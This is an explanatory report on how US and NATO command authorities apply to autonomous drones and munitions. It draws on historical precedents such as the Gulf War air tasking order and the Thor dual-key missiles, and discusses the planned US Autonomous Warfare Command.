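# Command and Control of Autonomous Military AI Systems Across Services and Allies

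## What does it mean to command an autonomous system?

Command and control is the authority by which commanders direct forces, together with the staffs, procedures and communications they use to exercise it. Autonomous military systems are machines, such as drones, uncrewed boats and some munitions, whose software does work that a crew or remote pilot would otherwise do. Armed forces now use them in large numbers. Ukraine alone fields about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

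A commander who needs to use autonomous systems as one force will rarely own all of them. Some belong to another service or an ally, and companies hold much of the software. Armed forces have long lent units to one another by dividing authority into degrees and handing over only as much as the job needs. But officers and lawyers wrote those degrees for units with people in them, so it takes some care to work out what authority they give a commander over a machine.

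### Command and control are different things

NATO's capstone doctrine, *AJP-01*, defines command as the authority formally given to an individual member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control forces. Control is a narrower authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of organisations outside the commander's normal line, and it includes responsibility for seeing that orders take effect. Put simply, command is the lawful authority to give orders to forces, with responsibility for the result, and control is the means and procedures by which a commander directs forces and checks what they do.

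On a crewed ship, authority and control are seldom separated for long. If the radio fails, the captain still knows the orders and can judge what the admiral would want. An uncrewed boat that loses its link has only its software and its last instructions, so its commander keeps full authority over it but has no way to use that authority. Conversely, an engineer at a software company may be able to change how the boat behaves without having any authority to give it orders.

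A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains responsible for the outcome. NATO holds this position, as does *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a guide from J7, the US Joint Staff directorate that handles joint training.

### Degrees of authority in the United States

Congress set the highest American degree of command by statute, in chapter 6 of Title 10 of the US Code (current text in U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Combatant Commands*, 2024). The Army, Navy and Air Force departments train and equip forces. Their secretaries, at the Secretary of Defense's direction, assign some of these forces to combatant commands, the top-level commands that direct forces from several services in a region or for a function. Orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, bypassing the services. Only the Secretary of Defense can authorise moving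 an assigned force to another combatant command.

A combatant commander may direct all aspects of operations, joint training and logistics, set the chain of command, organise and employ forces as he or she thinks necessary, and assign command functions to subordinates. Congress gave the commander weaker authority over administration, support and discipline, which he or she may coordinate and approve only as far as the mission requires, though this includes control of resources and equipment. The service that supplied the force, known as the force provider, does the rest of the work of running it. According to Wikipedia's *Combatant command*, the commander cannot delegate combatant command authority itself and instead passes down one of the lesser degrees of authority.

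The definitions of those lesser degrees come from Joint Publication 1, the senior US doctrine publication, as Joint Staff J7 quoted it in 2017. That publication now has two volumes, and the second, *The Joint Force*, covers command and control mechanisms, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series*. The current wording may therefore differ in detail.

An officer with operational control may organise and employ the force, assign its tasks, choose its objectives and give whatever direction the mission requires. The service keeps administrative control, which covers matters such as personnel and supply. Tactical control is much narrower. It covers only detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres within the operational area, for missions or tasks already assigned. *Joint Staff Organization*, an Army course text, states that tactical control brings no authority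 over the unit's organisation, administration or logistics. An officer with tactical control can tell a drone unit where to fly and when to be there, but cannot break the unit up or change how it maintains its aircraft.

In a support relationship, a superior tells one subordinate commander to aid, protect, complement or sustain another, without transferring any forces. The supporting commander continues to direct the supporting force. Joint Staff J7 describes the general idea as having access to a capability rather than owning it. This may be the easiest arrangement for autonomous machines, since a naval unit can strike a target at an army commander's request while its own personnel keep control of the machines. Coordinating authority is weaker still, because its holder can require others to consult but cannot make them agree.

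The American command scheme depends on a rule that two commanders may not exercise the same command relationship over the same force at the same time. The rule applies only to commanders, so it does not prevent a programmer from changing the force's software while a commander is directing that force.

### NATO's degrees, and where they differ

A force in a multinational operation has two chains of command, one to the alliance or coalition commander and the other to its own government. The government may attach national caveats, which limit how an allied commander may use its forces. It then gives another commander a stated degree of authority over the force through a formal act called a transfer of authority. NATO recognises five main degrees of authority.

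| Degree | What the holder may order | What stays with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Anything, in operations and administration alike | Everything: this degree exists only inside a national service, and no NATO commander has it |
| Operational command | Missions and tasks for subordinate commanders; deployment; reassignment of forces; delegation of lower degrees | Administration |
| Operational control | Particular missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place; deployment; delegation of tactical command or tactical control | Separate use of the unit's parts; administration; logistics |
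| Tactical command | Tasks that serve a mission from higher authority; delegation of tactical control | Choice of the mission; administration |
| Tactical control | Detailed and usually local movements and manoeuvres for tasks already assigned | Choice of the task, and all that the higher degrees contain |

Nations normally transfer operational command or operational control of their forces to a NATO commander. NATO doctrine treats operational control as the usual minimum when one commander is to have authority over all forces in an area. A nation can also transfer some control over logistics, but even then the commander has only the authority over nationally owned stocks that the transfer document grants.

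The American and NATO lists look alike, but the American one has no operational command or tactical command. More awkwardly, both include "operational control", but the term means different things in each. An American officer who holds it in the US sense may organise the force as the mission requires, but in the NATO sense it does not allow the officer to employ a unit's components separately. Staffs are used to working within this limit with a tank battalion, but it could matter every hour with a squadron of forty small drones, because the point of having forty is to split them into groups and send them to different places.

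Australia, which is not a NATO member, warns its officers in doctrine that not every potential ally will use the terms with exactly the same meaning (quoted in Wikipedia's *Command and control*). A coalition therefore has to write down which definition it is using.

### What makes a weapon system autonomous

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select targets and engage them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Selecting means picking out a particular target from what the sensors detect, and engaging means using force against it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days.

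The definition depends on what the operator still has to do, not on how sophisticated the system is. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not meet it if a person picks every target. Navies have had weapons that do meet it for decades, such as ships' defensive guns with an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of the directive, already allowed such weapons to defend bases and crewed vessels, under human supervision, against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. It classed weapons that engage only what an authorised operator has already selected separately, as semi-autonomous.

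The autonomy of newer weapons is harder to judge. Bondar and Mande write in the CSIS paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a platform and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. They later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than the directive's test, which it probably does. They have in mind a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. A weapon that does only the last part of that list on its own, after people have done the rest, could still count as autonomous under the directive.

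Bondar and Mande also want a wider definition of an autonomous weapon system. They would include any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands munitions. They argue that the existing test is functional, so where the choice is made should not matter. This seems right for software that picks a target and sends a munition at it without anyone's approval. But they would also include any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that only ranks intelligence reports for a human analyst might then count as a weapon, which would lose the distinction the original test was meant to draw.

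### Three layers at which someone can direct a machine

People disagree about definitions because a modern machine takes direction at more than one level. CSIS distinguishes the platform from the orchestration software above it. For questions of command, it helps to use three layers by dividing the platform into the software that keeps the machine moving safely and the software that decides how it does its job, since these can come from different makers and change at different times.

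The vehicle is the airframe or hull with its engine, sensors and autopilot. A person directing a machine at this layer steers it or sets its heading, speed and height. Most drones in Ukraine still work this way and need a constant link to a person, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. They also need many people. Bondar and Mande count three to six to hit a target with one first-person-view drone (one whose pilot sees through its camera): a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the strike.

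Mission autonomy is the software that determines how the machine carries out its task. Directing a machine at this layer means giving it a goal and limits, such as an area to search, a time to return and a description of what it may attack. The software plans the route and search pattern, compares camera images with what it was trained to recognise, and selects an approach. In an autonomous weapon system, this software commonly selects the target.

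Orchestration software combines sensor data and assigns tasks to many machines at once. It builds a shared picture of the situation, keeps aircraft out of one another's way and tracks whose drone is where. A commander who directs a force through it can order the force to watch a strait and stop any boat that lays mines, without naming a machine. The software assigns the search to a surveillance drone already nearby. The drone's mission autonomy plans a search pattern over the water, and its autopilot flies it. When the drone reports a suspicious boat, the orchestration software proposes the closest armed machine for the attack or, if its settings allow, assigns that machine directly.

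Bondar and Mande want the US military to have a layer of this kind that works across services, so that an Army surveillance drone could cue a Navy loitering munition that was closer. A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles until it has a target, then dives onto it and explodes. They write that every drone manufacturer currently ships its own orchestration software, and complain that AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND and Anduril's Lattice each solve the problem only for their maker's drones.

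The layers do not match the degrees of authority well. Steering a vehicle is close to what tactical control has always meant. Orchestration software, however, assigns tasks, which in NATO terms belongs to tactical command, one degree higher. It also selects individual machines from their units, and NATO's operational control does not include the authority to employ a unit's components separately. On a plain reading of these definitions, a country could lend its drones under a narrow degree of authority, connect them to an ally's orchestration software, and in practice hand over more authority than it agreed to. The standard definitions do not prevent this on their own, but a careful transfer document could do so by stating which tasks the software may assign.

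### Why authority over a unit stops short of its software

Suppose a commander has operational control of a drone squadron and wants its aircraft to stop classifying fishing boats as possible targets. If the operators can change this in a settings menu, the commander can order them to do so. If the change requires a new version of the recognition model, ordering the squadron to make it will not work, because the squadron cannot produce that version. The software owner is whoever can change, restrict or withdraw the software, and may be a company, a military service or a state.

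That position has four parts, which different parties can hold. The first is the code, which includes the trained model if the system learned from examples. Without the code, nobody can change what the machine does beyond the options its maker built in. The second is the update channel. These machines usually accept new software only if it carries the right cryptographic signature, so whoever holds the signing key decides which version runs. The third is the recordings from past missions, which engineers need to find out why a machine misjudged something and to train a better version. The fourth is the licence, the contract that sets out who may use the software and for what.

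A commander in the field is seldom a party to the licence for the software their units use. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon made the targeting software Maven Smart System the backbone of its joint command network. According to CSIS, the Marine Corps holds an enterprise licence for it and the Army has its own contract. An officer who is given operational control of Marine and Army units does not become a party to either agreement.

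Of the formal degrees of command, the American combatant commander's, which includes control of resources and equipment, could most plausibly cover software. But in the statute, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints it, that power concerns the commands and forces assigned to the commander, and a software company is not an assigned force. The lower degrees offer less basis for controlling software. The nearest traditional equivalent of a software update is supply or maintenance, and an American officer with tactical control has no authority over logistics. NATO commanders never receive administrative control, which includes supply and services. Commercial firms that provide communications and information systems to NATO's tactical headquarters take direction from the alliance under contracts and other arrangements. A commander can enforce such a contract only through the body that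 signed it.

This division between owner and commander did little harm with older equipment, because a spare part only restores a machine to its earlier condition. A software update, however, can change which objects the machine treats as targets. If the owner sends one during an operation, the commander may be directing a weapon that selects targets differently than it did when it took off.

A commander who had the code would still not be completely free to change or use the weapon. In the 2012 edition of its directive, the Department of Defense required new testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, and told combatant commanders to use such weapons in line with their design, testing and certification. A field unit that rewrote its target recognition software and used it without new testing would have breached the directive.

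A commander who distrusts a new software version can still ground the machine or confine it to an area where a mistake would do little damage. Before accepting a force, the commander can ask its owner to put software terms into the transfer of authority, as nations already do with logistics terms. A government can also buy the code, and Bondar and Mande argue that the US military should own the orchestration layer. These options all depend on the owner's consent or on not using the machine, so they give the commander much less authority than he or she has over a crew.

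### An invented task force

A hypothetical three-nation task force shows how the parts of command can be divided. Its American commander has tactical control of three armed machines: an American drone (A), a British loitering munition (B) and an Australian uncrewed boat (C). Once an operator has activated it, each can select and engage targets without further intervention, so all three are autonomous weapon systems. Because Australia is outside NATO, the three governments have agreed in writing to use NATO's definition of tactical control. The commander tasks the machines through one company's orchestration software, and all three run another company's image-recognition model.

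| Part of the invented task force | Who owns it | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | US Air Force | Administration and logistics; operational control stays with the American air component commander, who directs all the air forces in the operation |
| Loitering munition B | United Kingdom | Full command; operational control stays with a British officer |
| Uncrewed boat C | Australia | Full command; operational control stays with an Australian officer |
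| Mission autonomy of A, B and C, apart from the image-recognition model | The US Air Force, the United Kingdom and Australia, each for its own machine | The code and the update channel |
| Orchestration software | The first company | The code and the update channel; the US government has a licence to use the software |
| Image-recognition model | The second company | The trained model and the update channel; each of the three governments has its own licence |
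| Recordings from the machines' sensors | The country whose machine made them | The decision whether to share them with the other two countries or with either company |

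## How have other weapons with several owners been put under one commander?

The commander of the hypothetical task force directs machines that belong to three countries. American and allied commanders have had to fight with weapons belonging to other services or countries before, under arrangements that ranged from assigning each force its own area to merging all targets into one plan. The best-documented examples involve aircraft, nuclear weapons, special forces and the Thor missiles that the United States based in Britain.

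### Vietnam: a separate area for each service

During Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, the Air Force flew from land bases and the Navy from carriers, and neither could give the other orders. At first they took turns in three-hour periods. According to Vietnam Air Losses' *Route Packages (Nov 1965)*, even aircraft from two Navy carriers sometimes met over the same area without knowing about each other's attack. The two services also competed for targets and resources, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Route Pack 6*.

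In December 1965 Admiral Sharp, the head of US Pacific Command, divided North Vietnam into six areas called route packages. Air Force fighters, which had longer range, generally took the inland targets, while Navy aircraft took those near the coast, according to the Air Force History and Museums Program's *Route Packs in Vietnam*. Each service could then plan most of its strikes alone and kept its own aircraft, crews and chain of command.

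No air commander had authority over the whole effort. Seventh Air Force, which controlled the Air Force's fighters in Vietnam and Thailand, reported to the American command in South Vietnam for operations there and in North Vietnam's southernmost route package, and to Pacific Command for the rest of the North. Unity of command, the principle that a single commander should direct all forces working towards one objective, was lost early in the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

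*Control, Coordinate, or Deconflict?*, a study in a Royal Air Force journal, reports that senior Air Force and Navy leaders were openly satisfied with the divided command and changed little in three years. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the arrangement worked well, since it left each service free to run its own war. Route packages kept the two services' aircraft apart, but they gave no air commander the means to move aircraft to areas where they were needed more.

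### The 1986 bargain over Marine aircraft

Marine ground troops rely on Marine aircraft for support, and the Marine Corps has long worried that an air commander from another service would send those aircraft elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to settle this by endorsing the Omnibus Agreement of 1986. Under the agreement, a Marine commander keeps operational control of his own aircraft, according to Marine Corps papers on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War documents.

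The agreement also requires him to give the joint force commander any sorties (single flights by one aircraft) that his own troops do not need. The joint commander assigns these through the air component commander and may also assign missions to Marine aviation for unity of effort. The Marines and the Air Force could therefore cite different clauses to support their positions.

The Marine Corps read the agreement narrowly. In the papers on GulfLINK, Marine writers argued that Marines provide air power "as sorties, not as assets", and that the air component commander can coordinate sorties but has no operational control over units not assigned to him. They added that authority to task the aircraft, rather than the sorties, would in effect be operational control. The Corps still declared full support for an air component commander, on the understanding that the post did not change the 1986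 terms.

The Marine argument about tasking applies to orchestration software. If an owner agrees to supply ten drone flights a day but lets an ally's software choose which drone goes where, the owner has in effect supplied the drones themselves, not just the flights.

### One air commander in the Gulf War

On 10 August 1990, eight days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, General Norman Schwarzkopf of US Central Command made Lieutenant General Charles Horner of the Air Force his air component commander. The fullest account of how this worked is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by Eliot Cohen, a civilian scholar. The survey quotes critics from other services freely, but it relies heavily on interviews with Horner, so its picture of his good relations with fellow commanders comes partly from him.

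Horner could plan, coordinate, allocate and task air operations within priorities that Schwarzkopf set. He was also responsible for air defence and airspace control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support*. For interdiction (attacks on enemy forces and supplies before they reach the battlefield), he had only coordinating authority over the other services, and disputes went to Schwarzkopf. Schwarzkopf copied the Marine terms of 1986 into Horner's order without resolving what they meant.

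The main tool for directing this force was the air tasking order, a daily schedule that told each unit which missions to fly. From 31 January 1991, two weeks into the air war, the staffs prepared it in roughly these steps:

1. Schwarzkopf apportioned the air effort, deciding how much of it to spend on each purpose. Horner made recommendations, but Schwarzkopf had the last word.
2. Seventy-two hours before the order took effect, Horner and Schwarzkopf's deputy, Lieutenant General Calvin Waller, drew up a first allocation of sorties among the ground commanders.
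3. The ground commanders reviewed the allocation and could request changes. Horner and Waller considered these and gave Schwarzkopf a final recommendation 48 hours before the order took effect.
4. Planners under Brigadier General Buster Glosson wrote a Master Attack Plan. Each evening Horner and Glosson briefed Schwarzkopf, who approved the targets or demanded different ones.
5. Staff in the control centre in Riyadh turned the plan into the tasking order, which also arranged times over target and support such as escorts and jamming. They tried to get it to units 12 hours before it took effect.
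6. During the flights, controllers aboard radar and command aircraft could redirect missions. Units then reported their results, which the planners used for later orders.

The centre had more work than it had prepared for. Glosson said the system should have supported at most 2,400 sorties a day, but by about the tenth day he was asking for more than 3,000. The centre's staff grew from about 300 in peacetime to nearly 2,000. On 13 February they noted in their log, with some irony, that the order had gone out on time but had needed 231 changes.

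### What the services and allies disputed

Horner tried to reassure the other owners. The Marine commander, Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, recalled him saying, "I don't want your airplanes. I just want to win the war." Horner traded Air Force sorties for Marine ones and did not regard this bargaining as a loss of authority. But the Marine air commander, Lieutenant General Royal Moore, admitted after the war that he had "kind of gamed" the process. He thought it responded too slowly to a fast-moving battle, so he put a huge number of sorties into the order and cancelled many of them later. This gave him aircraft in the air every few minutes to use as he saw fit, although on paper they were part of the common plan.

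The Navy had practical and political complaints. Its carriers had no terminals for the Air Force's computer system, so aircraft had to deliver the order each day. Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur complained to Horner on 23 January that the order had been late since the third day of the war. An Air Force liaison officer reported that Navy staff created a "fleet defence" category of sorties to attack targets they thought the regular process left out.

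Horner had earlier rejected what he took to be a Navy proposal to bring back route packages. U.S. Air Force historians think he may have misunderstood it, because a liaison officer described it as a request for a backup order in case an attack disabled the Riyadh centre. They also point out that Horner eventually accepted something much like route packages when he divided Iraq between the forces he directed from Riyadh and a task force in Turkey.

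Army commanders complained bitterly that the Air Force was not hitting the targets they had chosen. They had no formal way to argue their case because Schwarzkopf had not set up a senior board where component commanders could debate targets. He told them that all the aircraft were his and that he would send the planes where they needed to go. Officers from the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff later said he had probably been wrong not to create a board.

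Allies kept still more of their authority. The American and Saudi commands remained separate and worked in parallel, but their officers prepared the tasking orders together. The President could not delegate his responsibility for the American rules of engagement to a coalition, and the United States could not impose its rules on the other members. Schwarzkopf and Horner therefore had to persuade them to adopt the American rules, which took a long time.

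In proceedings from the Naval History and Heritage Command, a speaker at a wartime conference on Vietnam praised the fact that, unlike commanders in that war, Horner had a single targeting plan and could coordinate most, if not all, combat aircraft in the theatre. This was an improvement, but the Gulf War did not test it very hard because the coalition had far more aircraft than it needed. Horner acknowledged that he never had to decide whether a French, Marine or Saudi brigade would die for lack of air support. A shortage of aircraft would have shown much sooner whether their owners accepted his authority.

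### The nuclear war plan of 1960

By 1960 the Air Force, Navy and Army all had nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union or its allies. When services plan separately, two may attack the same target, each assuming its own weapon is necessary, and one service's explosion may destroy another's bomber. The government responded by merging their planning.

The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff was formed on 16 August 1960, according to its own later official history. It worked at an Air Force base in Nebraska, and its director also headed Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Its main product was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which took effect on 1 April 1961. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the plan as the first attempt to synchronise the three services' nuclear forces.

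President Eisenhower had already approved the idea of an "optimum mix" of targets. It required at least a 75 per cent assurance of delivering a weapon to each bomb release line, the point where an aircraft drops its bomb, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP-62 Brief* (1961). The planning staff then combined military and urban-industrial targets. By late April 1961 it had merged two categories of targets into one list of 725 aiming points for the forces on alert, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

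The staff also used "strike timing sheets" to route bombers and missiles to their targets so that they would not destroy one another, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Services could object during planning. Within a month of its creation, the staff had a written policy for handling dissents, which Blouin and Ingelido circulated in September 1960 in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*.

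The planning staff did not command the forces in its plan. The Navy kept command of its missile submarines but had to fit their weapons into the common target list. This was still a large concession, because once planners have fixed the target and the time of attack, the weapon's owner has little left to decide about its use. It also mattered who wrote the plan. The head of Strategic Air Command ran the staff, and Air Force officers held most of its posts.

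The historian David Rosenberg called the plan a "technical triumph in the history of war planning". Integration reduced interference between weapons but did not make the attack smaller. The plan was inflexible, and its estimated death toll was 108 million Soviets and 104 million Chinese. Within months of its adoption, a White House adviser warned in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the plan's basic concepts might not suit the Berlin crisis. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted alternatives to attacking cities, and the next version had five strike options.

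### Special Operations Command: a force with its own budget

Each American service had its own special forces, and Congress concluded that the services were neglecting them. In 1986 it passed the Cohen-Nunn Act, which required a unified command for these forces (Boykin, 1991, *Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict Legislation*). James Locher, who worked on the reform, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon had resisted because it preferred conventional war and did not want missions such as counterterrorism and counterinsurgency.

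US Special Operations Command began work in April 1987. It trains and equips special operations forces and usually provides them to the regional combatant commanders, who direct the missions. Unlike an ordinary force provider, it has its own line in the defence budget and can develop and buy equipment that only special forces need, without waiting for a service to do so. The services still supply its people and the equipment that these forces share with the rest of the military.

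Senator William Cohen, one of the law's sponsors, recalled in an account by Defense Media Network that the services accused him of creating a new service. He said he only wanted to blend their existing units. He had to make one real concession and leave out the Marine Corps, because it would not give up its reconnaissance units. The Marines did not form a component of the command until February 2006, almost 19 years after the command started, according to a USSOCOM history.

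Special Operations Command is the nearest American model for the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, and its authority to buy equipment is the part most relevant to software. Unlike most commands, it can write its own contracts, so it can require access to code or advance notice of updates as a condition of buying. But it can do this only for equipment it buys itself, not for machines that a service bought or an ally lent.

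### Thor: two keys to one missile

In February 1958 the United States and Britain agreed to station Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. Sixty eventually arrived, each with a range of about 1,500 miles. The Royal Air Force operated them in 20 squadrons, while Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History*. American law required the warheads to stay under US control. The United States paid the dollar costs and Britain set aside £10 million for the sites, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

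Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, used archives and the recollections of RAF officers to reconstruct how Britain and the United States shared control of the missiles. The two governments had to decide jointly to launch, and either could prevent a nuclear launch by withholding its order. Each squadron received orders through two channels at once, from the US Strategic Air Command and from the British Air Ministry through Bomber Command. At the site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

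The desire to launch quickly soon weakened the separation between the owners. Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, but a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours to make ready, compared with 15 minutes if its warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was warned that the American claim to exclusive custody would now rest on one of two keys, and that Britain could make the same claim based on the other.

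The keys were not foolproof either. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The US Air Force and the missile's manufacturer, the Douglas Corporation, then set about correcting the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to expose its faults. Thor never received the coded locks that the United States later put on other nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott think it barely possible that a British crew could have armed a missile without permission, and almost inconceivable that the lone American officer at a launch could have overridden the British veto.

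During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles ready at 15 minutes' notice. Twigge and Scott found that he apparently did not consult American authorities, although US officers working with the missiles would have known. The Americans could veto a launch but not an alert. This gap was serious because Washington was treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow might fire them, and Moscow could have interpreted the Thor alert the same way.

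### Who tasks, who supplies and who can refuse

| Arrangement | Who tasks | Who supplies | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route packages, from 1965 | Mostly each service in its own areas | Air Force and Navy | Pacific Command, above both services |
| Gulf air command, 1990–91 | The air component commander, within Schwarzkopf's priorities | US services and allied air forces | Schwarzkopf; Marines for aircraft that their own troops needed; allied governments for their own forces |
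| Single nuclear plan, from 1960 | The joint staff assigned targets in advance; the President would order an attack | Air Force, Navy and Army | The President; a service could only dissent during planning |
| Special Operations Command, from 1987 | Usually the regional commander | Special Operations Command, with people from the services | The Secretary of Defense, who controls transfers between commands |
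| Thor, 1958–63 | Both governments, by separate channels | United States: missiles and warheads; Britain: crews and sites | Either government |

### How far the comparison holds for autonomous machines

In the Gulf system, owners supplied missions and kept operational control of their equipment, and this is the feature that best fits autonomous machines. The three owners in the invented task force could do the same, offering the commander a number of flights or patrols each day. Software could also prepare the tasking order much faster than Horner's planners, who worked largely with paper and pencil. The U.S. Air Force historians concluded that better control would have required an interactive, automated planning process.

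But Horner was commanding people who could work out what he meant. When he became worried about British losses in low-level attacks, he suggested a multinational board on tactics rather than ordering a change, and he believed that the British took the hint. He also expected pilots to use their judgement, and remarked that those who ignored parked enemy aircraft while bombing an airfield had missed the big picture. An autonomous weapon cannot take a hint, so in the invented task force, the British officer with operational control of loitering munition B would have to interpret it and then find out whether the munition had a setting to match.

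The older arrangements also relied on equipment staying the same between the plan and the attack. Nuclear planners could calculate when a bomber would pass a given point because no one could change its speed or route remotely overnight. Suppose Australia updates the software on uncrewed boat C after the invented task force's staff has written the day's orders. The boat may take another route or search in a different pattern, so the staff's plan for keeping the machines apart may be wrong. A tasking order should therefore name the software version as well as the machine, and owners should agree not to change the software while the order is in force.

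A veto is harder to adapt to autonomous weapons. Thor's keys controlled one decision, because the missile's target was fixed before launch. An autonomous weapon may choose its target after launch, so an owner who consents to the launch also consents to a choice the software has not yet made. Software could give owners finer control than a key, for example by blocking attacks in a certain area or on a certain type of target. But whoever controls the update channel might then be able to remove that block from every machine at once, whereas the engineers who corrected Thor's fault had to work on the missiles themselves. For a Thor-style veto over munition B in the invented task force, Britain would need both a launch key and the image-recognition company's agreement not to change the model between Britain's consent and the attack.

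## Should autonomous systems have a command of their own?

The US Department of Defense plans to create a command for autonomous systems, US Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), by 1 October 2027. A four-star officer would lead it, like those who run American operations in the Middle East or the Pacific. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wants it to combine drone programmes that the services now run separately. In early December 2026 the command was still a proposal, and Congress had not passed a law for it. The published plans did not specify whether it would direct machines in combat or only supply them to the commanders who do.

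### How the plan grew

The Pentagon first tried to fix how it bought drones. Under President Biden, it started Replicator, an effort to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Replicator ran into technical and procurement trouble, and the Pentagon dissolved it in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*. The Pentagon put its replacement, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, inside Special Operations Command because that command could move quickly, work across the services and buy equipment flexibly, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

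Major General Steven Marks, the group's director, told senators in March 2026 that it was a proof of concept for organising missions that span all the services (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). Its operators and engineers worked side by side and changed the technology as they tested it. Marks said this had shortened development times, but gave no figures. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group "a pathfinder" and said it tested drones and orchestration tools with companies, while the services would run many of the resulting programmes.

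On 29 April Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). A sub-unified command is a lasting joint organisation inside a combatant command, from which it takes its authority. US Forces Korea, for example, belongs to Indo-Pacific Command. Hegseth did not say which combatant command the new one would belong to. Inside Government Contracts described Special Operations Command as the most likely, because the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was already there.

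In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed a full combatant command. About three weeks later Hegseth created a new post, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). According to Military Times, the manager answers to Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg and oversees the development, purchase, fielding and upkeep of uncrewed systems across the department. The post took over supervision of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Defense Innovation Unit and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defences against small drones.

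Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on 30 September, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico. He said it would have "service-like authorities", which suggests it would have powers over equipment and careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. To prepare for it, he set up Project Agincourt, with Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, as chief executive and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, as chief operating officer. They are to spend a year testing a way of buying weapons in which operators, engineers and companies work in short cycles and units near the front have more say over spending. Exercises, and combat where possible, would show which machines deserve larger orders.

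*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth said in October that each service would set up a component command. The Army had already begun on 1 October, when Acting Secretary Adam Telle ordered a new Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Telle also told the Army to give one official central authority over buying autonomous systems, to expand careers in robotics, and to speed up the fielding of machines such as autonomous resupply boats by fiscal 2028. A strong Army organisation could become AutoWarCom's best component, but also its main competitor for money and engineers.

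West and Strasiser sent senior Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained. It gave the project three near-term deadlines:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, confer with Congress on the proposed buying and service-like powers.
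- By 7 January 2027, nominate the first permanent commander.

AutoWarCom's target for October 2027 is "initial operational capability", the military's term for when an organisation can begin to do its job in a basic form. Even if it meets that target, it may open with only part of its staff, forces and powers.

### Southern Command's regional unit

On 21 April 2026 US Southern Command, the combatant command for Central America, South America and the Caribbean, announced a Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command, which is smaller than AutoWarCom despite the similar name. General Francis Donovan, who leads Southern Command, ordered its creation. Its job is to use machines in one region, while AutoWarCom would serve the whole military. The Pentagon declined to say whether the Southcom command was the sub-unified command Hegseth promised eight days after the announcement.

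The unit will use aerial, surface and underwater drones with different levels of autonomy. Its likely missions include sea patrols, action against drug traffickers, strikes, disaster relief and training, according to DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess*. Southern Command gave no date for full operation. A spokesperson said only that a new command needed "a deliberate and phased approach". Southern Command was to work with the services and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to staff and equip the unit.

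The command will also work with regional allies and partners to disrupt cartels and respond to large natural disasters, according to Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Donovan argued that the region's varied terrain made it a good place to try new methods, and that its security forces were eager to take part. In March he had told senators he hoped autonomous systems would improve data-sharing between American and partner forces.

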